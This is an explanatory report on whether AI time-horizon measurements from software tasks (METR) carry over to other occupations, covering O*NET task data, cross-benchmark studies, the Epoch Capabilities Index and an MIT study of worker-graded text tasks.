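# Do AI capabilities measured on software tasks carry over to other occupations?

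## What a time horizon measures and how jobs are divided into tasks

A time horizon expresses what an AI system can do in units of human working time. Researchers find out how long each task in a set takes a skilled person, then see how often the AI succeeds at tasks of each length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to those results predicts success half the time. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of horizons against model release dates soon became a reference point well outside the field. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) recounts that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law, and that the chart helped set off calls for a slowdown in AI development from people such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie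 Sanders.

Nearly all the tasks behind METR's time horizon chart come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but people read it as a forecast for work in general, including accounting and paralegal work. Whether that reading holds depends on how METR calculates the time horizon and on what other jobs look like when they are divided into tasks.

### From timed humans to a horizon

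*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) began with 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a collection of software problems that take a person between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research problems. The other 66 were new tasks, each a single step of a developer's work that takes one to 30 seconds, included so that even the weak models of 2019 could score above zero. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip. Every task is self-contained and a program scores the result. The set that METR used through most of 2026 had 228 similar tasks.

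METR paid professionals in the three fields to do these tasks and timed their work. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended a university in the world's top 100. Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the effect of one very slow attempt. The calculation excludes failed attempts, and on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Where METR has no usable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian report that this is the case for 29% of the 228 tasks, which tend to be the longer ones. When it released the larger set in January, METR (2026) noted that it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

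AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them run commands and see the results, then attempt the tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on every task. METR later used six runs, according to its web page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A run counts as a success if it reaches the level of a competent human, and as a failure otherwise.

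The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which here means a straight line between the logarithm of a task's length and the log-odds of success. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an even chance has log-odds of zero. For each agent the fit is

log-odds of success = β × log₂(h / t)

where t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers that METR estimates from the runs. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β is the slope. With the logarithm in base 2, it is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length.

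Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon. Its log-odds are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−1.2), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, which makes the log-odds −1.2 and the chance about 23%.

| Human time for the task | Distance from the horizon | Log-odds | Chance of success |
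|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 doublings shorter | 2.4 | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 2.3 doublings shorter | 1.4 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 doublings shorter | 1.2 | 77% |
| 4 hours | at the horizon | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 2 doublings longer | −1.2 | 23% |
| 64 hours | 4 doublings longer | −2.4 | 8% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, here 48 minutes, or about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 50% horizons were four to six times as long as their 80% horizons. Some papers give the slope per tenfold increase in length instead of per doubling, which turns a slope of 0.6 into 2.0.

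The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on roughly a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured in the time a person needs for a task, not the time an agent can work unattended, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour math problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them.

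The people whose times METR uses have never seen the code, know nothing of the conversations that led to the request, and have only the written instructions. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would be much quicker. On a small set of METR's own internal code changes, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. So if a job takes a maintainer one hour and a contractor ten, an agent needs something like a ten-hour horizon to have an even chance of completing it. In occupations where most of the skill is knowing the client or the case, the gap could be as wide or wider.

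### The software trend and how firm it is

GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days over that period, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. For the 2024 models alone, the doubling time was 143 days, and later models have followed this faster trend.

By the end of 2025 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, gave a median guess of 24 hours for the end of that year. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at around 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the newest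 models passed nearly all of METR's tasks and METR had few harder ones. By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR updated its time horizon measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, on which models did less well. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports, citing the technology publication The Information, that on the main trend the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated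 their trend to a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, with a central estimate of mid-2029. From a 40-hour week, 167 hours is about two doublings away, which at 3.6 months each would take until the summer of 2027.

METR's doubling time is less sensitive to uncertainty in human task times than its horizons are. Its analysis treats each task's human time as exactly known, although some of these times come from a handful of attempts and others are guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, carried that uncertainty through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error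 of up to that size, the true figure for a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor as well, so the line on a logarithmic chart moves up but keeps the same slope. Only an error that changes with the length of the task can alter the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, which nobody outside METR can test. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR before the latest updates, passed on a similar worry from a colleague. Most of the long tasks have times that were estimated rather than measured, so a consistent misjudgment there could distort how much the trend sped up in 2025.

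Nguyen and Fithian examined how hard the 228 tasks are for AI, rather than how long they take people. Difficulty rises steadily with human time, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that growth has been exponential. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reports that four statistical models fit the past data equally well but give very different forecasts, so it is uncertain whether exponential growth will continue.

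### How O*NET divides work

Most estimates of which jobs AI could affect start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the usual source for lists of what workers do. O*NET groups the about 900 occupations for which it has detailed data into 23 job families, such as Management, Legal, or Healthcare Support. Each occupation has a list of tasks, around twenty on average, with ratings of how important and how frequent they are, mostly from surveys of people in the job.

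The Legal family, for example, includes lawyers, judges, mediators and paralegals. A paralegal's tasks include preparing documents such as briefs and wills, investigating the facts of a case, and gathering and analyzing research material such as statutes, court decisions and legal articles. O*NET links that last task to a work activity shared with other legal occupations, researching legal materials to help with a decision. That activity falls under "Getting Information", one of 41 broad activities that apply across the whole economy. O*NET also rates how much each occupation requires each of 52 abilities, such as written comprehension, which a paralegal obviously needs.

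Occupations in the database share activities, so an AI that does well at an activity in one occupation may also do well at it in another. This inference is weaker for broader activities. "Getting information," for example, covers both looking for a bug in a simulation's input files and looking for the ruling that decides a case.

O*NET also doesn't record how long a task takes or what counts as doing it properly. Gathering and analyzing legal research might mean spending 20 minutes checking that a decision still stands, or three weeks comparing the law of fifty states. An O*NET task covers thousands of different assignments, whereas a METR task is a single assignment with fixed instructions and a scoring program. To measure a time horizon for paralegal research, someone has to write specific assignments, time paralegals on them, and decide how to grade a memo. These choices all affect the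 result, and grading a memo is harder than grading code, which either passes its tests or doesn't.

### Level, rate and shape

Suppose somebody has done all that and has a curve for each AI model on paralegal work. A result from software could hold for paralegal work in three ways, and arguments about whether the trend is "general" often fail to distinguish them.

The level is the length of the horizon. In a follow-up on other kinds of tasks, METR found similar exponential trends at quite different levels. If the horizon is 40 hours for software and five hours for paralegal work, paralegal work is three doublings behind. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, that gap is only a delay of about 11 months.

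The rate is how fast the horizon grows, and a difference in rate compounds. If software and paralegal work both start at a horizon of 40 hours, but the software horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the paralegal horizon every 7.2, then after two years the first will have grown about a hundredfold and the second about tenfold. Knowing that the two horizons match today therefore helps very little in predicting where they will be in two years.

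The shape, given by the slope β, is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The four-hour agent from the worked example has a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. An agent with the same four-hour horizon but a slope of 0.3 would succeed on 35% of 16-hour tasks, compared with 23% for the first agent. But its 80% horizon would be only about ten minutes, compared with 48, so a firm that needs dependable work could give it only much shorter tasks. Shape also affects how fast the horizon appears to grow. If both agents improved by 0.3 in log-odds at every task length, the first agent's horizon would rise by about 40%, while the second's would double. Two fields can therefore show different doubling times even though AI is improving at the same pace in both.

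If a model's success rate does not change with task length, the curve is flat and there is no meaningful time horizon to report. This has come up even within software. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's collection of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with whether a model could do it. The METR author who mentions this had expected price to be a decent proxy for hours of work and could not explain the result.

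The question about other occupations therefore has three parts: whether AI's time horizon on their tasks is as long as it is on software, whether it is growing as fast, and whether success falls off with task length in the same way. One view is that horizons grow at the same rate across occupations and that differences in their length reflect a delay. Another is that AI is improving at nearly all text-based work at once, and that its success falls off much less steeply with task length than METR found. A third is that the gains will carry over mainly to work whose results someone can check quickly, whatever the occupation.

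## The case that software shows a general trend

There is a reasonable argument for reading METR's chart as a forecast for accountants and paralegals. The models that do METR's software tasks are general-purpose, and people use the same few models for nearly everything else they ask of AI. A new model that is better at software is usually better at mathematics and science questions too. Researchers who have measured time horizons in other fields have also found exponential growth. And an agent that can program can write its own tools for work unrelated to software. If all this is right, the software doubling time is the best available guess at how fast AI is improving at a paralegal's tasks, even if the paralegal time horizon is much shorter today.

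So the argument is mainly about the rate of progress. It can hold even if capability levels differ greatly between software and other occupations, because those differences would only be delays. Its proponents seldom mention the shape of the trend.

### One model, many kinds of work

The premise about general-purpose models is the easiest to defend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, lists record results in software engineering, computer use, web browsing, cybersecurity, science and professional work. The model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, calls AI an "everything machine" because each new generation of models tends to improve in many areas at once.

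Software skill may also carry over more directly, because an agent can write a program to do another occupation's work. Suppose a clerk needs 80 hours to match 5,000 invoices against a company's bank payments, and a programmer needs two hours to write a script that does it. An agent with a two-hour software horizon would then have an even chance of finishing the clerk's job. For jobs like this, the agent's horizon could be longer when measured in the clerk's hours than in the programmer's.

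In some fields, agents already do their work by writing code. The paper *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes agents that produce 3D content by writing programs for modeling software and game engines. Other agents write code for a visual design, render it and compare the result with the specification. OpenAI made Astra faster at general computer use, such as apartment hunting and filling in tax forms, by updating the software around its coding agent, Codex.

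Programs help most in jobs whose inputs and outputs are already files. They help less when an invoice doesn't match the records, because someone has to call the supplier or know that this customer always pays two bills at once, and a script does neither. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* attributes agents' success in software to four conditions that software meets and other digital fields meet to different degrees. Operating a computer through its screen doesn't fully meet them, since it replaces text with pixels and clicks.

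Cotra argues that very few year-long software projects are a single task in the way that an hour-long bug fix is. Most big projects consist of pieces that each take a few weeks, so agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might be able to keep a project of any size moving. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. The argument could also apply to other occupations, but a legal case or a corporate merger would presumably be as hard to divide, and perhaps harder, because fewer of the goals are written down.

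### METR's test on other benchmarks

In July 2025 METR looked for its trend outside its own tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* derives time horizons from published scores on nine existing benchmarks, or standard test sets, covering contest math, science questions, programming problems, operating a computer or a website, and questions about videos. It also uses data on Tesla's self-driving system.

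Where a benchmark had scores for individual questions, or for groups such as easy, medium and hard, METR fitted the same kind of logistic curve as in its software study to estimate the horizon and the slope. For multiple-choice questions, it set the curve's minimum to the chance of guessing correctly, which is 25% with four answers. If more than half the models had a slope below 0.25 per doubling of task length, METR judged the link between length and difficulty too weak to give a meaningful horizon.

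Many benchmarks publish only one overall percentage, which is not enough to estimate both a slope and a horizon. For those benchmarks, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the average on its software tasks. It then chose the horizon that made the curve predict the published score, given how long the benchmark's tasks take people.

How much the assumption matters depends on the score. Take a benchmark in which half the tasks take a person 10 minutes and the other half 40 minutes:

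| Assumed slope per doubling | Horizon implied by a 60% score | Horizon implied by a 95% score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 52 minutes | 330 hours |
| 0.6 | 33 minutes | 12 hours |
| 1.0 | 29 minutes | 3.4 hours |

At 60% the three answers are fairly close. At 95% they range from half a working day to two months of full-time work, although no task in the benchmark takes longer than 40 minutes. METR tested its shortcut on the software tasks, where it could check the answer. The shortcut's horizons were usually within 25% of the properly measured ones and always within a factor of two. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with a real slope much steeper than 0.6, the shortcut overestimated the horizons of high-scoring models and made growth look too fast.

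The human times are also rough estimates. For one math benchmark, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa attempted 28 practice problems against the clock and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, Kwa estimated 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, using a rule of thumb from preparing for job interviews. METR says that any single benchmark's result is noisy and that the evidence comes from the overall pattern.

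The best models had similar time horizons across text-based intellectual fields, roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest math, competitive programming and METR's own software tasks, so software was not an outlier. Their horizons on computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, at a minute or two. On OSWorld, a benchmark in which models operate a desktop computer, more than 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicks may therefore explain much of the gap on OSWorld, but probably not on WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark where models can read a page's underlying structure.

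The intellectual fields had doubling times of two to six months, with contest math near three, and computer use seemed to be growing about as fast. A 40- to 100-fold gap is five to seven doublings, so at four months each, computer use was about two years behind. METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential. This is the best evidence for the general view, although the computer-use figure depends on the assumed slope. When METR has only an overall score, it infers the number of doublings by roughly dividing the rise in the score's log-odds by the slope. A rise of 1.2 gives two doublings with a slope of 0.6, but four with a slope of 0.3 and one with a slope of 1.2. The estimated growth rate for computer use could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two.

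Tesla's system doubled its time horizon only about every 20 months. METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task, and took its data from a website that combines surveys with tracking apps. It notes that Waymo, which doesn't publish comparable figures, is probably far ahead. Tesla's software is also a specialized driving system, so it is a poor counterexample to a claim about general-purpose models. But the comparison shows that AI capabilities in two fields can both grow exponentially at very different speeds.

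The study gives the general view little support on how success falls as tasks get longer. The slope of that decline was about the same for weak and strong models on METR's software tasks, LiveCodeBench and a mock version of a US high-school math contest. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the slope flattened as models improved, until the best ones did almost as well on long questions as on short ones. Questions about videos showed almost no link between length and difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that line gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the test.

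To see whether irrelevant footage was hiding a link between video length and success, METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which records how much of each video is relevant to the question. Success fell by less than one percentage point per doubling of the relevant footage, and the data were consistent with no relationship. METR suspects that questions about long videos don't take more steps to answer than questions about short ones. The same could be true of much office work. A lawyer checking whether a contract allows early termination might need to read one clause or piece together twenty, and the contract's length is a poor guide to how many.

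### Horizons measured since 2025

Most of the later measurements are in cybersecurity. In June 2025 the researcher Sean Peters applied METR's method to five hacking benchmarks and found a horizon of six minutes, doubling about every five months (*Extending cyber task horizons*). By April 2026 Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, had used the same method with the help of ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder, the firm found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024 (*AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had horizons of about 3.2 hours.

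Going from six minutes to 3.2 hours takes five doublings, or more than two years at five months each, but less than one year passed between the two studies. Either progress was much faster than both estimates of the doubling time implied, or the studies measured different things. Peters says the earlier work has clear limitations. Levels measured by different teams are hard to compare even within one field. With that caveat, Opus 4.6's hacking horizon was about a quarter of the 12 hours that METR estimated for it on software, a lag of about 11 months at Lyptus's recent rate.

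The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures 80% horizons on its own set of hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that these horizons have doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software results at the same success rate. AISI made the 4.7-month estimate in February, three months after estimating a doubling time of eight months. Over two years, horizons would grow about 34-fold at the newer rate, compared with eightfold at the older one. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends.

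AISI is running out of hard tasks, as METR did. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon, so its published horizons understate what the models can do.

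These results support the view that software shows a general trend in how fast AI improves and, roughly, in how capable it is. They don't extend that view far beyond software, because METR's own set already includes cybersecurity tasks, and a break-in to a test system is about as easy to check as a program. A similar result for paralegal work would be much stronger evidence.

There is less evidence on computer use. If the gap between software and computer-use horizons were still 40- to 100-fold, a software horizon of one work week would now correspond to a computer-use horizon of 24 to 60 minutes. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long per task. Under METR's assumed slope of 0.6, the higher score implies a horizon about 45% longer, and a slope of 0.3 implies one slightly more than twice as long. These results don't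 show how long the horizon is, because horizons are measured by the time a person would need, and the roughly 40 minutes per task is the time Astra takes.

### A common factor in test scores

Another kind of evidence doesn't depend on measuring how long tasks take people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark is useful only for a while. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, and a current model would get nearly everything right on an older benchmark, so neither benchmark can track progress from GPT-2 to current models.

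Epoch's solution comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Epoch estimates all three from the scores, without using release dates or computing power. It can compare two models that share no benchmark if other models' scores connect the benchmarks they took. Epoch sets the arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

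The curve has the same form as METR's, with an estimated difficulty in place of the logarithm of human time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted an early version of the index to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It used about 60% of the models in METR's data to derive a conversion from capability to software horizon, then tested the conversion on the rest. The index, which includes math, science and vision tests, explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Individual benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, predicted the horizon less accurately than guessing the average would have. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon.

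Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark and compared the rankings. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analyzed models' scores as if they were people's scores on an intelligence test and found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. Psychologists infer a general factor in human intelligence from the same pattern.

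Comparing models released years apart inflates these correlations. Claude Opus 4.5 will outscore GPT-2 on almost any test, so two benchmarks could be strongly correlated across six years of models but barely correlated among models released in the same month.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation among models, then for the one that accounts for the most of the remaining variation. The first sum captured about half the variation and gave positive weights to all the benchmarks that mattered most in it. The second was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tasks in which an agent operates software and negative weights to vision and very hard math. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, hence the title. Other analyses have disagreed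 about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one of which found a single general factor while the other found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modeling.

Epoch's essay offers two explanations for the main component. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one separately because customers want models that have all of them. Scores would rise together in both worlds. The essay takes the Claude pattern as a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and did not get exceptional math along with it. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, though that spending could also be producing skills that generalize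 well.

The difference matters mainly in fields that developers aren't paying to improve, where progress would continue in the deep world and nearly stop in the contingent world.

Models do specialize, but so far only slightly. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the software advantage in most generations of Claude models, while the math deficit may be shrinking. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Astra at 166 overall and 164 on software, and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 overall and 167 on software. By the five-point rule, a three-point difference is about 0.6 of a doubling, or two months of progress at the current software rate. But these comparisons cover only math and software, where every leading developer competes.

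### Fields that the benchmarks leave out

A correlation across models, however high, doesn't fix the level or the rate in a field that nobody has tested. Suppose that horizons on legal work follow software horizons exactly, according to the rule

legal horizon = a × (software horizon)^b

where a and b are positive numbers. Every model then has the same rank on both, and the rank correlation is 1 whatever a and b are. But a sets the level and b sets the rate. If b is 0.2, the software horizon has to double five times for the legal horizon to double once, so a four-month doubling time in software goes with a 20-month one in law. That is the pace METR found for Tesla.

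Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for math, software and cybersecurity, but they can't show whether these fields improve at different rates. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, the method scales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

The pool of benchmarks is also narrow. At least five of the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch's main component require a model to write code, and most of the others test math, science or reasoning. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, even though that field is very close to software. Epoch had to add 34 of them to build a cybersecurity index, and nobody has done the same for social work or sales.

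Epoch's scale also measures how difficult tasks are for AI, which can differ a lot from how difficult they are for people. Some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* responds by adding human results and splitting the single scale into four skills. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that the index measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which is related to capability but not the same. Epoch's own evidence comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard for Epoch's employees, including the two models at the top of the index.

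METR expects the real world to be harder than its benchmarks too. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can train models on similar tasks through trial and error. METR doesn't know how large the resulting gap is, or whether it is a fixed factor or a difference in the rate of progress. It also suspects a selection effect, since researchers may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress within months. Even on similar tasks, computers can reach top human performance years apart. They beat the best humans at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019.

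METR has the least data on the fields where AI is furthest behind. Computer use was the only field with a short time horizon, so METR could not tell whether such fields tend to catch up or stagnate. METR also notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the US are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of both. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The last few skills AI acquires would probably determine when it could automate a whole economy, and the nine benchmarks test hardly any skills that might be among them.

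## The case that AI improves across text work at once

METR's comparisons outside software used existing benchmarks, so they covered only tasks that researchers had chosen to build benchmarks for. A group at MIT instead gave AI models thousands of tasks from O*NET's lists of what people do in their jobs, asked people with experience of each job to judge the answers, and fitted the same kind of curve as METR. The models did fairly well on nearly every kind of text work and improved on all of it at about the same pace. Task length made surprisingly little difference.

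This study is the most direct test so far of whether the software curve holds for other occupations. Matthias Mertens led it with eight colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a joint research group of the university's computer science laboratory and its Initiative on the Digital Economy. The team published first results in April 2026, based on about 17,000 ratings, and a revision in July based on nearly 61,000.

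### Asking workers to grade the answers

The team had GPT-4 estimate how much time a text-only chatbot could save on each of the 18,786 tasks in O*NET, and kept the 11,768 with estimates above 10%. GPT-5 then turned each task into six specific assignments of at most about 150 words, and checked that a text answer would be enough and that the assignment included all the necessary information. The results so far cover more than 6,000 of the 11,536 tasks that passed these checks.

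In one assignment, a waiter has to write three checks by hand for a table of five because the restaurant's payment system has failed. The checks have to account for happy-hour discounts, separate taxes on food and alcohol, and a gift card, which takes a person about five minutes. Another assignment, preparing a status presentation on a software project that is three weeks late, takes four hours. A third, designing a nine-month program to train future supervisors at a manufacturer, takes a week.

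Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote the answers, which could be up to 700 words long. The judges were Americans on the survey platform Prolific who had worked in the occupation for at least six months. Each judge rated five answers to an assignment without knowing that AI had written them. A 1 meant that someone would have to start from scratch. A 7, the lowest score the team counted as a success, meant that the answer was just good enough to use without edits. An 8 meant average work, and a 9 meant better than average for a human. One failing answer to the waiter's assignment charged the table twice for a shared plate of calamari.

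The judges also reported how long the assignment would take a person, and the team used these times to measure task length. The team discarded about a third of the data, including responses from people who failed attention checks or gave implausible times.

### Waves and tides

Across all models and tasks, 60% of the answers succeeded. The log-odds of success fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task length. In *How will AI automation hit*, an article for MIT's business school, Murray translates this as a drop of six to seven percentage points in the success rate. METR's average for software tasks is a fall of 2.0 in log-odds, more than seven times as steep.

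The difference is easiest to see at a single date. The team published an equation for the best models of each period:

log-odds of success = 0.44 + 0.41 × (years since January 2023) − 0.31 × log₁₀(task length in minutes)

The table uses it for August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The last column is an approximation that combines GPT-5's software horizon of two hours and 17 minutes with METR's average slope.

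| Human time for the task | Text work, MIT equation | Software, METR curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 78% | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 74% | 79% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 70% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 66% | 25% |
| 40 hours | 61% | 8% |

Mertens's team calls steep curves "crashing waves" and flat ones "rising tides". On a steep curve, AI can do nearly all short tasks and almost no long ones, and the length of task it can do grows as it improves. People whose tasks take a day see little change until AI can do tasks that long, and then they see a lot at once. On a flat curve, AI can already do some tasks of every length and gradually gets better at all of them. Mertens told Murray that "we see the water rising around everyone, step by step."

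A worker would see AI improve much more slowly on text work than on software. The best models' log-odds of success on text work rose by 0.41 a year. In software, a doubling every 143 days (the rate Kwa and colleagues found for 2024) and a slope of 0.6 per doubling give a rise of about 1.5 a year. At these rates, success on a software task of any given length would go from 10% to 90%, a log-odds rise of 4.4, in under three years. The same rise on a text task would take almost 11 years.

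Few text tasks start from a success rate as low as 10%. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% to just over 70% on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. If that pace continues, the team projects success rates of 88% to 97% on most text tasks by 2030. It treats this as an upper bound, because the projection assumes that developers can keep scaling up computing power and improving their algorithms as they have so far. The projection also counts answers that are only just good enough as successes. METR (2026) points out that some tasks, where errors are costly and hard to catch, need a success rate above 98% to be worth automating.

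Success rates for all the job families were within 20 percentage points of each other, from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for Installation, Maintenance and Repair. In log-odds that gap is 0.8, or about two years of progress at the team's rate. Computer and Mathematical occupations came in below average at 55.6%, even though AI developers have concentrated their efforts on software. These figures describe only the text tasks in each family. A mechanic's text tasks are things like explaining a repair, and AI can do well on them without being able to do the repair itself.

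The slopes varied more, but the evidence on them is thinner. In the April data, Personal Care and Service had by far the steepest slope, 0.93 per tenfold increase. Architecture and Engineering had 0.45, Management 0.31, and Computer and Mathematical 0.25. The team could distinguish the slope from zero in only six of the 22 families. The Legal slope, estimated from 50 assignments, was 0.04 with a standard error of 0.32.

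Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length, so the curve moved up without changing its slope. Large models, defined as those with more than 100 billion parameters, had a somewhat steeper slope than small ones, and their advantage was greatest on short tasks.

### Why a short doubling time can hide slow progress

The MIT team also calculated time horizons, and found that the 50% horizon on text work doubled every 2.7 months. That is faster than METR's 143 days for software in 2024, although the chance of success on a given text task was rising much more slowly. The arithmetic behind a doubling time explains this:

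doubling time in years = slope per doubling ÷ yearly gain in log-odds

The slope for the best models on text work is 0.31 per tenfold increase, or 0.093 per doubling. At a yearly gain of 0.41, the horizon doubles every 2.7 months. With the steeper software slope of 0.6 per doubling, the same gain would double the horizon only about every 18 months. The slope for all 41 models is 0.27 per tenfold increase, so a 2.7-month doubling time implies a yearly gain of 0.36, or eight to nine percentage points for a task near 60%. With the software slope, that gain would double the horizon about every 20 months. The software-slope figures only illustrate how much the slope matters, since nobody has measured text work on a software-like slope.

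Applying the same yearly gain of 0.41 to the April slopes gives a doubling time of about eight months in Personal Care, two months in Computer and Mathematical work, and 11 days in Legal. The Legal figure is implausible because a nearly flat curve gives a very short doubling time even when AI improves little. The MIT team says this is why it prefers to track success rates.

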